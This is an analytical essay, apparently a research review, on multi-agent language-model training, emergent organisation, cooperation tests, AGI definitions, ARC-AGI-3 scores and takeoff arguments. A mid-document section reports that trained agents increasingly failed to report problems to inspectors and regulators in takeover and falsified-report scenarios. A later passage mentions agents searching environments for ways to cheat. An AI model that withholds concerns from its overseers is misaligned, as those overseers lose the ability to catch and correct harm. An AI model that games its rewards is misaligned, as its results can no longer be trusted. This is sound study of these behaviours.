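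Some reviews were useful. In a task about designing an optical grating, a verifier recomputed all 30 test cases and found that a colleague's design failed every optical requirement. The colleague checked and agreed that its script had a bug. Other reviews were wrong. One agent wrongly corrected a colleague's reading of a molecule, and the colleague had to explain that the ring had four carbon atoms.

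Specialists also became more willing to help. The share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%. Attempts also became longer, but that alone would explain only a much smaller rise.

Many of these changes also appeared on tasks outside training, where the time limit was the same throughout. On EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering problems, lead roles rose from about 2% of hires to 8%. This is good evidence that the changes came from the trained weights and not just from longer deadlines. It doesn't show that leads or reviewers made the groups better, because nobody ran the trained model without them.

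### What the researchers built in

Much of the organisation existed before training. The scaffold made one agent the chief, had it design a team before starting work, and let only the chief hire and fire. Specialists had a tool for reporting to the chief. The researchers gave each group a hiring budget and penalised it for leaving places unfilled, so large teams are not evidence that having more agents helped.

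The model's starting point matters too. Before reinforcement learning, Zarov and colleagues trained it on 38,374 examples from another language model, GLM-5.2. They kept this set small to limit its influence, but the base model had already been trained on a lot of text about lead engineers and code review. They accept that both the scaffold and pretraining may have shaped the results, and suggest that a fairer test would let a group of equal agents organise themselves.

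A hierarchy can also appear without further training. Zarov and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5, given only messaging tools, formed two tiers while proving theorems, and about a dozen became sub-leaders. A team of the same model stayed flat on a different task. Since a frozen model can produce a middle layer when one seems useful, training in Avalon-M1 probably made the agents more likely to choose an arrangement that pretraining had already made available.

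The researchers didn't specify the middle layer, the move towards a single code owner or the growth in reviewing, so these changes are emergent. The arrangements are also familiar from human companies, so the replay explanation accounts for where they came from. Training explains why they became more common.

### Is a group better than one agent that thinks for longer?

Avalon-M1's average score across 16 held-out benchmarks and all team sizes rose from 46.3% to 51.8% after reinforcement learning. With the trained model, an organisation with eight hires did better than a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse in the organisation than alone on 12 of the 16. So training seems to have taught Avalon-M1 to use the set-up, though the other two models may have struggled more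 with unfamiliar tools than with teamwork.

But eight extra agents also do far more thinking than one. Zarov and colleagues ran two controls for this. In the first, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the second, eight agents attempted the whole task separately and another copy of the model picked the best answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

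| | One agent | Organisation with eight hires | One agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat a single agent, letting a single agent think longer produced about four fifths of the gain. The organisation outscored the separate agents by less than a point on average. Working together helped most on work that agents could divide up, such as the tasks in JobBench. Separate attempts were better when one of the eight was likely to find the answer and the selector could identify it. On the coding benchmarks, a full organisation usually did no better than one agent.

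The main benefit was speed. The organisation took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and a little over half as long as the separate agents. An olympiad problem took 48 minutes instead of 132. The separate agents were slow because the selector had to wait for the slowest of them and then read all eight attempts. These times come from a reconstruction that assumes a fixed number of tokens per second, which removes delays from a busy computer cluster, so users might see different times. But the organisation used four to eight times as many tokens as an ordinary single agent on nearly every benchmark.

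Hiring takes time, which can put a team behind a single agent on short tasks. When Zarov and colleagues gave research teams a fixed time to gather material, the organisation did worse than one agent at three minutes and better at the longer limits they tried. On EdgeBench, teams with two or four hires overtook a single agent after about 24 minutes. After 12 hours they scored 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent and 18.1% for a team with eight hires.

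These controls compare ways of using one trained model. They don't show whether training in groups was better than training alone, because the researchers couldn't afford to train a second copy as a single agent with the same computing power and environments. This missing comparison bears most directly on the claim about societies. It is also missing for much larger groups. Zarov and colleagues report that the group behind OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations had around 10,000 agents at once, and that OpenAI didn't attempt a run with a single agent.

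### How much time goes on coordination?

The cost of talking depends on who talks to whom. Suppose each link between two agents takes up a fraction c of each one's time. If all n agents talk to each other, every agent has n − 1 links and spends

c(n − 1)

of its time on them. If they communicate through a reporting tree, there are only n − 1 links in the whole organisation. Each link takes the time of two agents, so the average agent spends

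2c(n − 1)/n.

With a chief and one hire, n is 2 and both formulas give c. Avalon-M1's groups spent 12% of their working time on coordination at this size, so c is 0.12. With eight hires, n is 9. Full contact would take 0.12 × 8, or 96% of the group's working time, and a tenth agent would push it above 100%. A reporting tree would take 2 × 0.12 × 8/9, or about 21%. The measured share was 30%.

The groups were therefore much closer to a tree than to full contact, but specialists did more than report to the chief. They never spent more than about 3% of their time communicating with it. In larger teams, their contact with each other rose from 4.7% to nearly 12% of their time during training, which helps explain why the total is above the tree's 21%. Zarov and colleagues also counted all use of the shared archive as coordination, and the tree fits less well if that use is excluded.

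Large teams earned the most when they spent 15–20% of their time on coordination, and did worse than average when they spent almost none or more than 40%. This correlation doesn't show that the amount of coordination caused the difference, since groups may also talk more when a problem is hard.

The output of larger groups grew more slowly than their size. Zarov and colleagues fitted a curve in which output is proportional to N^β, where N is the number of hires. If β is 1, doubling the hires doubles the output. For lines of code, they found:

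| | β | Code from eight hires, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks overall | 0.41 | 2.3 times |
| Open-ended tasks | 0.66 | 3.9 times |
| Tasks with a fixed specification | 0.31 | 1.9 times |

The last two probably differ because a program that must match a specification needs a limited amount of code, while a task with many possible strategies leaves more for extra agents to do.

Zarov and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact exponents. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and eight hires is a very small range for this kind of curve. N also leaves out the chief. If the chief wrote as much code as each hire and output grew in proportion to the whole team, the same method would give an exponent of about 0.73. The exponent for open-ended tasks isn't far below that, so agents in those teams may have lost little of their individual output.

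### Did shared rewards make the agents more cooperative?

Zarov and colleagues tested versions of the model from different points in training on games and scenarios not used in training, running each scenario 30 times per version. In several tests, later versions did worse than earlier ones. They should have done better if sharing a reward had taught a general willingness to cooperate.

The clearest case is the stag hunt. Eight agents each choose between a stag, which gives a reward only if at least six of them choose it, and a hare, which gives a smaller but certain reward. The share of choices for the stag fell from 98% early in training to 56% by the end, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 out of three to 1.47. The agents reasoned more about the safety of the hare and the risk that others would not join in, but they did not talk more about self-interest.

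Groups seem to have differed in how much their members trusted each other. If every agent independently chose the stag 56% of the time, at least six of eight would choose it in only about 24% of rounds. The actual figure was 49%, so some groups must have kept coordinating while others gave up. The researchers quote agents that saw the first hunt fail and then chose the hare.

Results in the other games were mixed. In a public goods game, where agents decide what share of their resources to give to a common fund, contributions rose to 81% by update 100, fell to 31% by update 150, and ended at about the level of update 50. When agents could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout. Agents sharing a fishery never exhausted it, though the scenario description included the sustainable catch. Agents also became much less willing to spend resources on harming a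 rival team.

In another scenario, two of eight crew members had to leave for the rest to have enough air. The final version of the model failed in two of 30 runs. The crew drew lots, but most of those chosen declined to go, nobody volunteered, and the air ran out.

The results on oversight are more worrying, although the agents kept refusing to do harm. None of 2,400 agents took control away from a human committee when it had the chance, and at least 99% of engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But the agents told humans about problems less often:

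- In the takeover scenario, at least one agent raised a concern with an inspector in every run at update 50. From update 100 onwards, agents reported to the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs.
- In a scenario modelled on the July 2026 attack, agents reported to the evaluation team in 77% of runs at update 50 and in none by the end.
- With the falsified safety report, the share of engineers who told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, recovered to 68%, and ended at 53%.

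Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation. This is plausible, especially since writing to an inspector leaves less time to meet a deadline. But their experiments don't isolate the cause, and a single agent trained in the same environments might have changed in the same way. Reporting also rose and fell between neighbouring versions, so the final version's result may not reflect a trend. Still, in most of these runs some agent considered reporting but didn't, so a failure to notice the problem can't explain the decline.

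### What if the agents compete?

Avalon-M1's agents all share one reward. In self-play, a language model instead trains against copies of itself, for example in a game where one side's win is the other's loss. SPIRAL, one of the methods in Zhang's collection, works this way. Credit is easy to assign between two opponents because each has its own result.

Self-play also helps avoid tasks that are too hard or too easy, because a player facing an equal opponent should win about half its games. The chance that 16 such games all end the same way is about one in 33,000, so nearly every group of games produces a learning signal. The signal continues as both sides improve, which is the autocurriculum that Leibo and colleagues hoped for.

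Language models start with a command of language and general knowledge that the hide-and-seek agents lacked, but the same limits on transfer may apply to them. A contest between two players gives the players little reason to build shared institutions, so self-play is more relevant to the claim about general agency than to the one about societies.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines competition with joint work by creating a market. Every agent runs on the same frozen model and has two prompts, one for when to act and one for what to do. At each step, each agent uses its first prompt to decide whether to bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that just acted keeps any reward from the environment.

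Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor then bids 3, and a verifier bids 5 and earns a reward of 10. The planner pays its bid to the system, and each later agent pays its bid to the agent before it, so the planner makes a profit of 1, the executor 2 and the verifier 5. These payments divide the credit without anyone estimating each agent's share. If the verifier earns nothing, it loses 5, but the other two still make their profits. Their profits fall only after the verifier has gone bankrupt and nobody pays for their work, so the penalty for an early mistake can take a while to reach the agent that made it.

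Agents also pay rent. When an agent's wealth turns negative, the system replaces it with one whose prompt is meant to correct the failure. The system also periodically copies the richest agents, making small changes to their prompts. The population improves through selecting agents and rewriting their prompts, while the model weights stay the same.

A population of limited agents based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, which is worse than the 51.9% scored by a single unrestricted agent. The headline result, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, came from the population's best run. On questions about company finances, the population averaged 52.5%, against 45% for a single agent with all the tools.

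The market seems to have contributed less than rewriting prompts did. The finance score fell to 48.0% without auctions, but to 33.5% without copies of successful agents and to 26.0% without replacements for failed ones. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that changing only prompts may limit growth on tasks that need new skills. Their system is closer to Voyager's growing skill library than to the kind of training meant in the original claim.

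### Can one model contain a society?

A group might not need separate agents. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that models trained to reason at length do so partly by simulating a conversation. On 8,262 problems, they compared DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model with similar models that lacked this training. The reasoning models more often asked and answered their own questions and changed perspective, even in texts of the same length. Another language model, used as a judge, identified different "voices" in the text, such as a sceptical checker and one that looks for analogies.

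To test whether this helps, the researchers found a pattern of activity inside a smaller model that goes with words like "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened it while the model tried to solve arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model checked its working more often. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy slightly, to 23.8%.

This is strong evidence that the pattern matters, but weaker evidence that it matters because it is conversational. Strengthening a random conversational pattern helped only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. An expression of surprise might simply lead the model to look for a mistake, which is useful with or without a conversation.

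Kim and colleagues also trained small models with a reward for correct answers and format, and conversational behaviour increased without being directly rewarded. Models first trained on examples of dialogue improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on. So reinforcement learning on a single model can favour something like debate, probably because human text contains many debates that end in better answers.

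This may help explain why extra thinking by one Avalon-M1 agent recovered so much of the organisation's gain. An agent that can propose an idea and then criticise it already gets some of the benefit of having a colleague. Nobody has tested this explanation on Avalon-M1. "Society" is also a loose term for the result, since the voices share one context and one memory and last only until the answer is finished.

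### Do trained groups pass the five tests?

Avalon-M1's groups clearly pass the test that members change in response to each other. Agents fix bugs that reviewers find and take over work that colleagues hand them. They also divide labour. The scaffold let the chief assign roles, but the researchers didn't tell it to prefer one main builder supported by testers. The chief chose that arrangement more often as training went on.

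The evidence for conventions is less certain. Agents can react to messages with emoji, and thumbs-up reactions rose from about 0.5 to eight per attempt. Agents mostly used them to show that they had read something. Newly hired agents keep the custom even though each organisation starts with an empty message board. They do so because they have the same weights as the older members, not because the older members taught them. People use the thumbs-up the same way on message boards, so the choice of symbol probably came from pretraining.

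Every organisation of agents ends with its task, so no institution could outlast its members. The next organisation starts with slightly different weights, but no archive, reputation or rules from the last one. Agents also build on each other's knowledge for only a few hours, and what they learn survives only if a central training process turns it into weights. Human societies have no equivalent of this process, which can spread a useful habit to every agent in one update but keeps only what happened to be rewarded.

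The market in *Economy of Minds* has more continuity. Successful agents leave descendants with similar prompts, and later agents can benefit from what earlier ones got right. Specialists also survived competition from a generalist that had access to every tool. However, the researchers chose the first specialists and designed the market's rules, which the agents could not change. Self-play and the voices inside a reasoning model involve a kind of mutual influence, but no lasting organisation.

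To test whether training can produce a society, researchers would have to let a group of agents keep its archive and some of its members from one task to the next, replace the other members gradually, and reward the group over the whole sequence of tasks. The agents might then have a reason to keep good records and maintain useful rules for later members.

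## Would general agency amount to general intelligence?

The answer depends a lot on how general intelligence is defined. An agent that could pursue goals over many steps in unfamiliar kinds of environment would almost automatically meet some definitions but could fall well short of others. There are also serious arguments that training such agents would lead to general intelligence, even if agency alone doesn't amount to it.

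### Which definition?

GPT-4 shows how much a model's agency and intelligence can differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Bubeck and colleagues argued GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. But when GPT-4 ran in AutoGPT, it answered about 5% of the GAIA questions correctly.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main definitions of general intelligence by whether an AI must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it, and by how wide the range of tasks must be. The tasks range from anything at all to just the important things that people can do.

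*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by breadth, as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, using tests adapted from those designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing long-term memories. The total can hide a serious gap, since an AI that could not retain anything new would still score 90% if it were perfect at everything else.

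This definition has little to do with agency. Planning counts towards the reasoning score, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether responding to prompts is enough. A general agent could fail to meet the definition because it had no sense of rhythm, and a system that only answered questions could perhaps meet it.

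The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An agent that needed ten thousand attempts to master a job that people learn in a week would not meet this definition, even if it became very competent.

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to general agency, because employers usually want someone who can finish a job without constant help. However, the definition doesn't specify how the AI acquires its skills, so a company could meet it by training agents for one occupation after another. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could properly test whether a system meets the definition, because the list of tasks keeps growing. OpenAI has a benchmark of paid work called GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that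 the company published no GDPval score for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

Under a fourth definition, general agency and general intelligence are nearly the same thing. Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they counted every environment a computer could simulate. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nothing with finite resources could do well in all of them. They don't think humans are general either. Even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, would lose to programs that are not particularly hard to write.

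Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people have limited time, memory and attention. This disagreement seems to be mostly about what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Such an AI would be at least as important as AGI under most definitions of AGI.

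The learning definition is the most useful one for judging long training. Training can raise scores on breadth or paid work by covering tasks one at a time, and such gains would be weak evidence that the agent could handle tasks it hasn't trained on.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the boldest argument that agency leads to intelligence. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise the reward of an agent acting in an environment. In their example, a squirrel acting to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, collect them, decide where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. This one simple goal therefore requires perception, planning, memory and social intelligence.

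Silver and colleagues' main example in AI is the board-game program AlphaZero. It received a reward of zero until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all of them from this one signal. Silver and colleagues argue that the same approach in a world as rich as the natural one could produce further abilities, and perhaps every ability associated with intelligence.

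The first claim is that behaviour which earns the most reward in a rich world must display many abilities. This is plausible, and it is true by definition if "rich" means that success requires many abilities. The second claim is that an agent learning by trial and error would find this behaviour. Silver and colleagues call this a conjecture and acknowledge that a good enough agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered yet.

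Ngo's "hard paths hypothesis" is an objection to the second claim because training could settle on narrow tricks long before it reached anything general. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) goes further, calling the whole thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and saying it is supported by repeated assertion and no specific evidence. That seems too harsh given AlphaZero, though that evidence comes from board games.

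The squirrel also shows a problem with the argument, because it lives in the same physical world as people but has only a squirrel's intelligence. Silver and colleagues expect different rewards and environments to produce different forms of intelligence, so this doesn't contradict them. But it does mean that a rich environment isn't enough to produce general intelligence. Narrower ways of earning the reward also have to fail.

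Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned the idea into a research programme. They think AI companies have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human text that could improve a strong model, so progress will have to come from data that agents generate by acting. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

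Current reinforcement learning differs from what Silver and Sutton propose in at least two ways. Their agents would learn from streams of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's training mostly consists of separate attempts. Their agents would also get rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results or resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that learns from experts' opinions can't discover strategies the experts underrate.

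This is also their answer to the worry that agents only replay human text. An AI trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have thought about physics in Newton's terms and could have gone beyond Newton only by testing its ideas against the world.

The obvious difficulty is choosing the reward. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response to Silver and colleagues, concerns agents with several objectives and rewards made up of several numbers. Silver and colleagues had already pointed out that a single number can represent a weighted mix of objectives, but someone still has to choose the weights.

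Silver and Sutton suggest that a second neural network could work out the reward from what the user wants. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust their weights according to how satisfied the user is. The user's feedback would probably catch an agent that recommended pacing around the kitchen to raise the step count. It would work less well if harm took years to appear, or if the agent learned that flattery also raises satisfaction. Xiaomi had to search its software environments repeatedly for ways to cheat, even though tests can check software much more exactly than anyone can check a person's health. This suggests that Silver and Sutton's approach will work first where people can measure results quickly and accurately.

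Silver and Sutton think today's technology is already a sufficient foundation if researchers choose suitable algorithms. Sutton, one of the best-known advocates of learning from experience, has been more cautious about timing elsewhere. According to NUS News, he told an audience at the National University of Singapore that most current reinforcement learning algorithms can't learn continually or learn how to learn, and that he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. He also called language models a "momentary fixation", so he doesn't expect learning from experience to succeed through them.

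### Can new problems teach an agent to learn?

Even with a perfect reward, an agent stops improving once it has nothing left to learn from its environment. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) addresses this problem and defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable.

Suppose the observer has seen a system's first t products and tries to predict a later one, product T. The products are novel if, for any fixed t, the prediction error keeps growing as T increases. They are learnable if, for any given T, seeing more of the earlier products reduces the error. Television static is not learnable, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame. A fixed set of puzzles stops being novel once the observer has mastered it. Science has so far been both novel and learnable, because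 its future discoveries are hard to predict but people can understand them by studying what came before.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended, and that the components needed to build an open-ended system now exist. Algorithms can generate endless variations, and models trained on human data can partly predict which ones people would find interesting. The examples so far are more modest, since XLand and DeepSeek's environment-building agents produced huge numbers of new tasks but built them from limited kinds of parts.

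Training on a long supply of new problems may also build an agent's skill without teaching it to learn. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a domain only if they already know a lot about it and its answers can be checked exactly. In such a domain, a model can generate puzzles, solve them, train on the solutions that pass the check, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, it has seen nearly everything that could come up, so it hardly needs to adapt.

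The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, in which the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Models receive the grids as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or its colour code. The model had evidently been trained on much of this material.

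Among the earlier experiments, DeepMind's AdA is the best evidence against this objection, because training on many tasks made it quick to adapt to new ones. But DeepMind tested it in the same simulated world where it had trained. A better test would put an agent in environments unlike any it has trained in and measure how quickly it adapts.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to be that test. It consists of 135 small computer games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The prompt for AI models says only that they are playing a game and should try to win.

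The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures so that a model's knowledge of human culture would help as little as possible. They judged two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. Each game has several levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and carry out a plan, which is close to general agency on a small scale.

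The score depends on how many actions the AI needs. If it completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, *VISTA* (2026) gives the official level score as

min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. At five times as many, it would get 4%, and the foundation stops it there. Only actions in the game count, so the AI can think for any length of time between moves. The ARC-AGI-3 paper's printed formula applies the square after the cap, which would allow scores up to 132% and contradicts the 115% limit in its text.

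Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last, so an AI that completes only the first level scores at most 6.7%, however efficiently it played.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best of the models tested. If all 55 games in this part of the benchmark had five levels, an AI could get that score by completing the first level of four games at human efficiency and no other levels. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, ARC Prize's simple scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize said its March set-up had no harness, but that set-up also carried each reply over to the next turn, so the two look similar.

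ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results with a Provider Adapter, a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI had already reported gains from these two settings with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

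On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many people instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this isn't a fair comparison, because the 99.9% came from a different harness.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the adapter's score seems more relevant to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. Human players don't lose most of their reasoning after every move, and the adapter contains no hints about the games.

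Scaffolds with strategies for particular games are different. Opus 4.6's score in a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers had built with some of the public games in mind. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra may well be better than a typical person at these games, because "Humans can solve 100%" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, and the baseline for each level leaves out those who failed.

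Astra cost much more per game than the human players did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in OpenAI's announcement of the model. But ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove this, because the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, predictable rules and definite endings.

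The result is still strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat skills from training, but weaker evidence about what produced this ability. ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones, but its account doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. Even without such training, better pretraining or longer agent training could each have helped.

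The benchmark can measure little further progress. VISTA, a newer scaffold from October, has published scores on the 25 public games, but ARC Prize doesn't accept public scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. A program can get 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

### Are language models the wrong basis?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks they are. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his reasons for leaving Meta and starting the company AMI, where he is building "world models" instead. These systems predict how a situation will change, which lets an agent try out plans before acting.

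One of LeCun's arguments is that errors in a language model's output build up. In a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues, he writes that these errors diverge exponentially as the text gets longer. The same argument, applied to steps instead of tokens, is the usual explanation of AutoGPT's failures. Both versions leave out an agent's ability to correct its mistakes. Time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours, which suggests that errors have not limited agents in the way LeCun expected.

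His argument about world models is harder to assess. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games recorded, in a shorthand it had made up, where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models. With a scaffold that let it run code, Astra also wrote programs that modelled the moving guards in a maze game, then checked the programs' predictions against what happened. So a language model can build a world model when a task requires one, at least for a game.

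But these games are about as easy to write down as a world can be, with a small grid, 16 colours and no randomness. Goldfeder and colleagues are concerned with the physical world, which they consider too rich and unpredictable for a system to forecast pixel by pixel. We can infer very little from Astra's success about whether a language model could learn to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. This limitation matters much more if general intelligence includes physical work such as plumbing than if it means being able to do the work people do at computers.

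Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that aiming for generality is itself a mistake. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that no single learning method is best for every problem. They expect an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it covers every possible problem, including ones that are pure noise. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

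Their claim that tasks can compete for a model's capacity is better supported, and this competition may be one reason practice in one environment sometimes makes agents worse in others. They propose building the best specialists available and combining them into larger systems where necessary.

### Could a group be general where no member is?

If specialist agents can be combined, general intelligence might first appear in a group of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) calls this "patchwork AGI". Each agent would fall short of AGI, but the agents would have complementary skills and tools and pass work to one another.

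Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) make a similar argument about people in *Innovation in the Collective Brain*. They credit innovation less to lone geniuses than to populations whose members learn from each other and recombine old ideas. How fast a population innovates depends on its size, how well connected its members are, how accurately they copy each other, and how much variety there is to copy from. A person who grew up alone would not reinvent calculus, so it may be unfair to expect a single agent to match an educated adult, who has inherited thousands of years of other people's work.

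Having more agents could help a group solve new problems. If each agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 agents will solve it. If that agent writes down the solution and the others can use it, the whole group can then solve the problem.

AI agents are easy to multiply, but copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways. If each agent had a 1% chance of success and all made exactly the same choices, the group's chance would also be 1%. Mixing different models would add variety, though it might make the agents harder to coordinate. Agents can also copy files perfectly, but that doesn't guarantee that knowledge survives. In AI Village, agents retold the story of a charity's polite rejection until they were presenting it as proof of success.

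The former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy has questioned whether today's agents can accumulate knowledge. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a user can't tell an agent something once and expect it to remember. He suggested that people build up context during the day and that something during sleep moves the useful parts into the brain's long-term connections. Language models have no equivalent process. He expected fixing this and the agents' other shortcomings to take about a decade.

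Karpathy also saw no real culture among language models. They don't write books for each other or maintain a growing body of knowledge for their own use. He thought they might not be ready for it, and compared them to young schoolchildren despite how much they know.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, which supports his first point. Astra's progress since then doesn't clearly refute it. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps the notes it chooses for one game, and the test doesn't require it to remember that game a month later. Companies can turn experience into new weights by training another model, but they do this centrally and at intervals, and the individual agent doesn't decide what to keep.

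His point about culture looks somewhat weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents wrote notes for each other and newcomers used them. But this lasted only days, and the agents were all working on one narrow problem. TerraLingua ran for many generations, but its agents seem to have survived longer when they couldn't read what earlier ones had written.

A group could therefore meet some definitions of general intelligence well before any member does. A company of specialised agents might outperform people at most paid work, just as an aircraft manufacturer can build a plane that no employee could build alone. It would meet the learning definition only if it could also learn unfamiliar work about as quickly as people do. Good records would help its agents reuse a new skill, but one of them would first have to work that skill out.

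## Would such agents make a rapid takeoff more likely?

Such agents would probably make a rapid takeoff more likely if they can do AI research and not only the programming it involves. A company could then add researchers as fast as it found computers to run them on. But a takeoff within months also requires that new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, and that the agents don't spend most of their time waiting for experiments and training runs. Societies of agents mainly affect how much a company gains by running more copies, which matters only once a single copy can do useful research.

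### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known case for a very fast takeoff. He thought that an AI that improved its own design would then be better at finding the next improvement, so one project might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in weeks or even hours. One of his reasons was that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and not very different in design, yet only humans build rockets. He took this as evidence that a modest improvement in a mind can greatly increase what it can do.

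The economist Robin Hanson argued against him in a long exchange in 2008. Hanson thought innovation comes from many small advances by many people and firms, who copy and trade them, so no single project is likely to get far ahead of everyone else. He still suggested, in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), that intelligent machines could make the world economy double in weeks or months instead of about 15 years, with the whole economy growing together.

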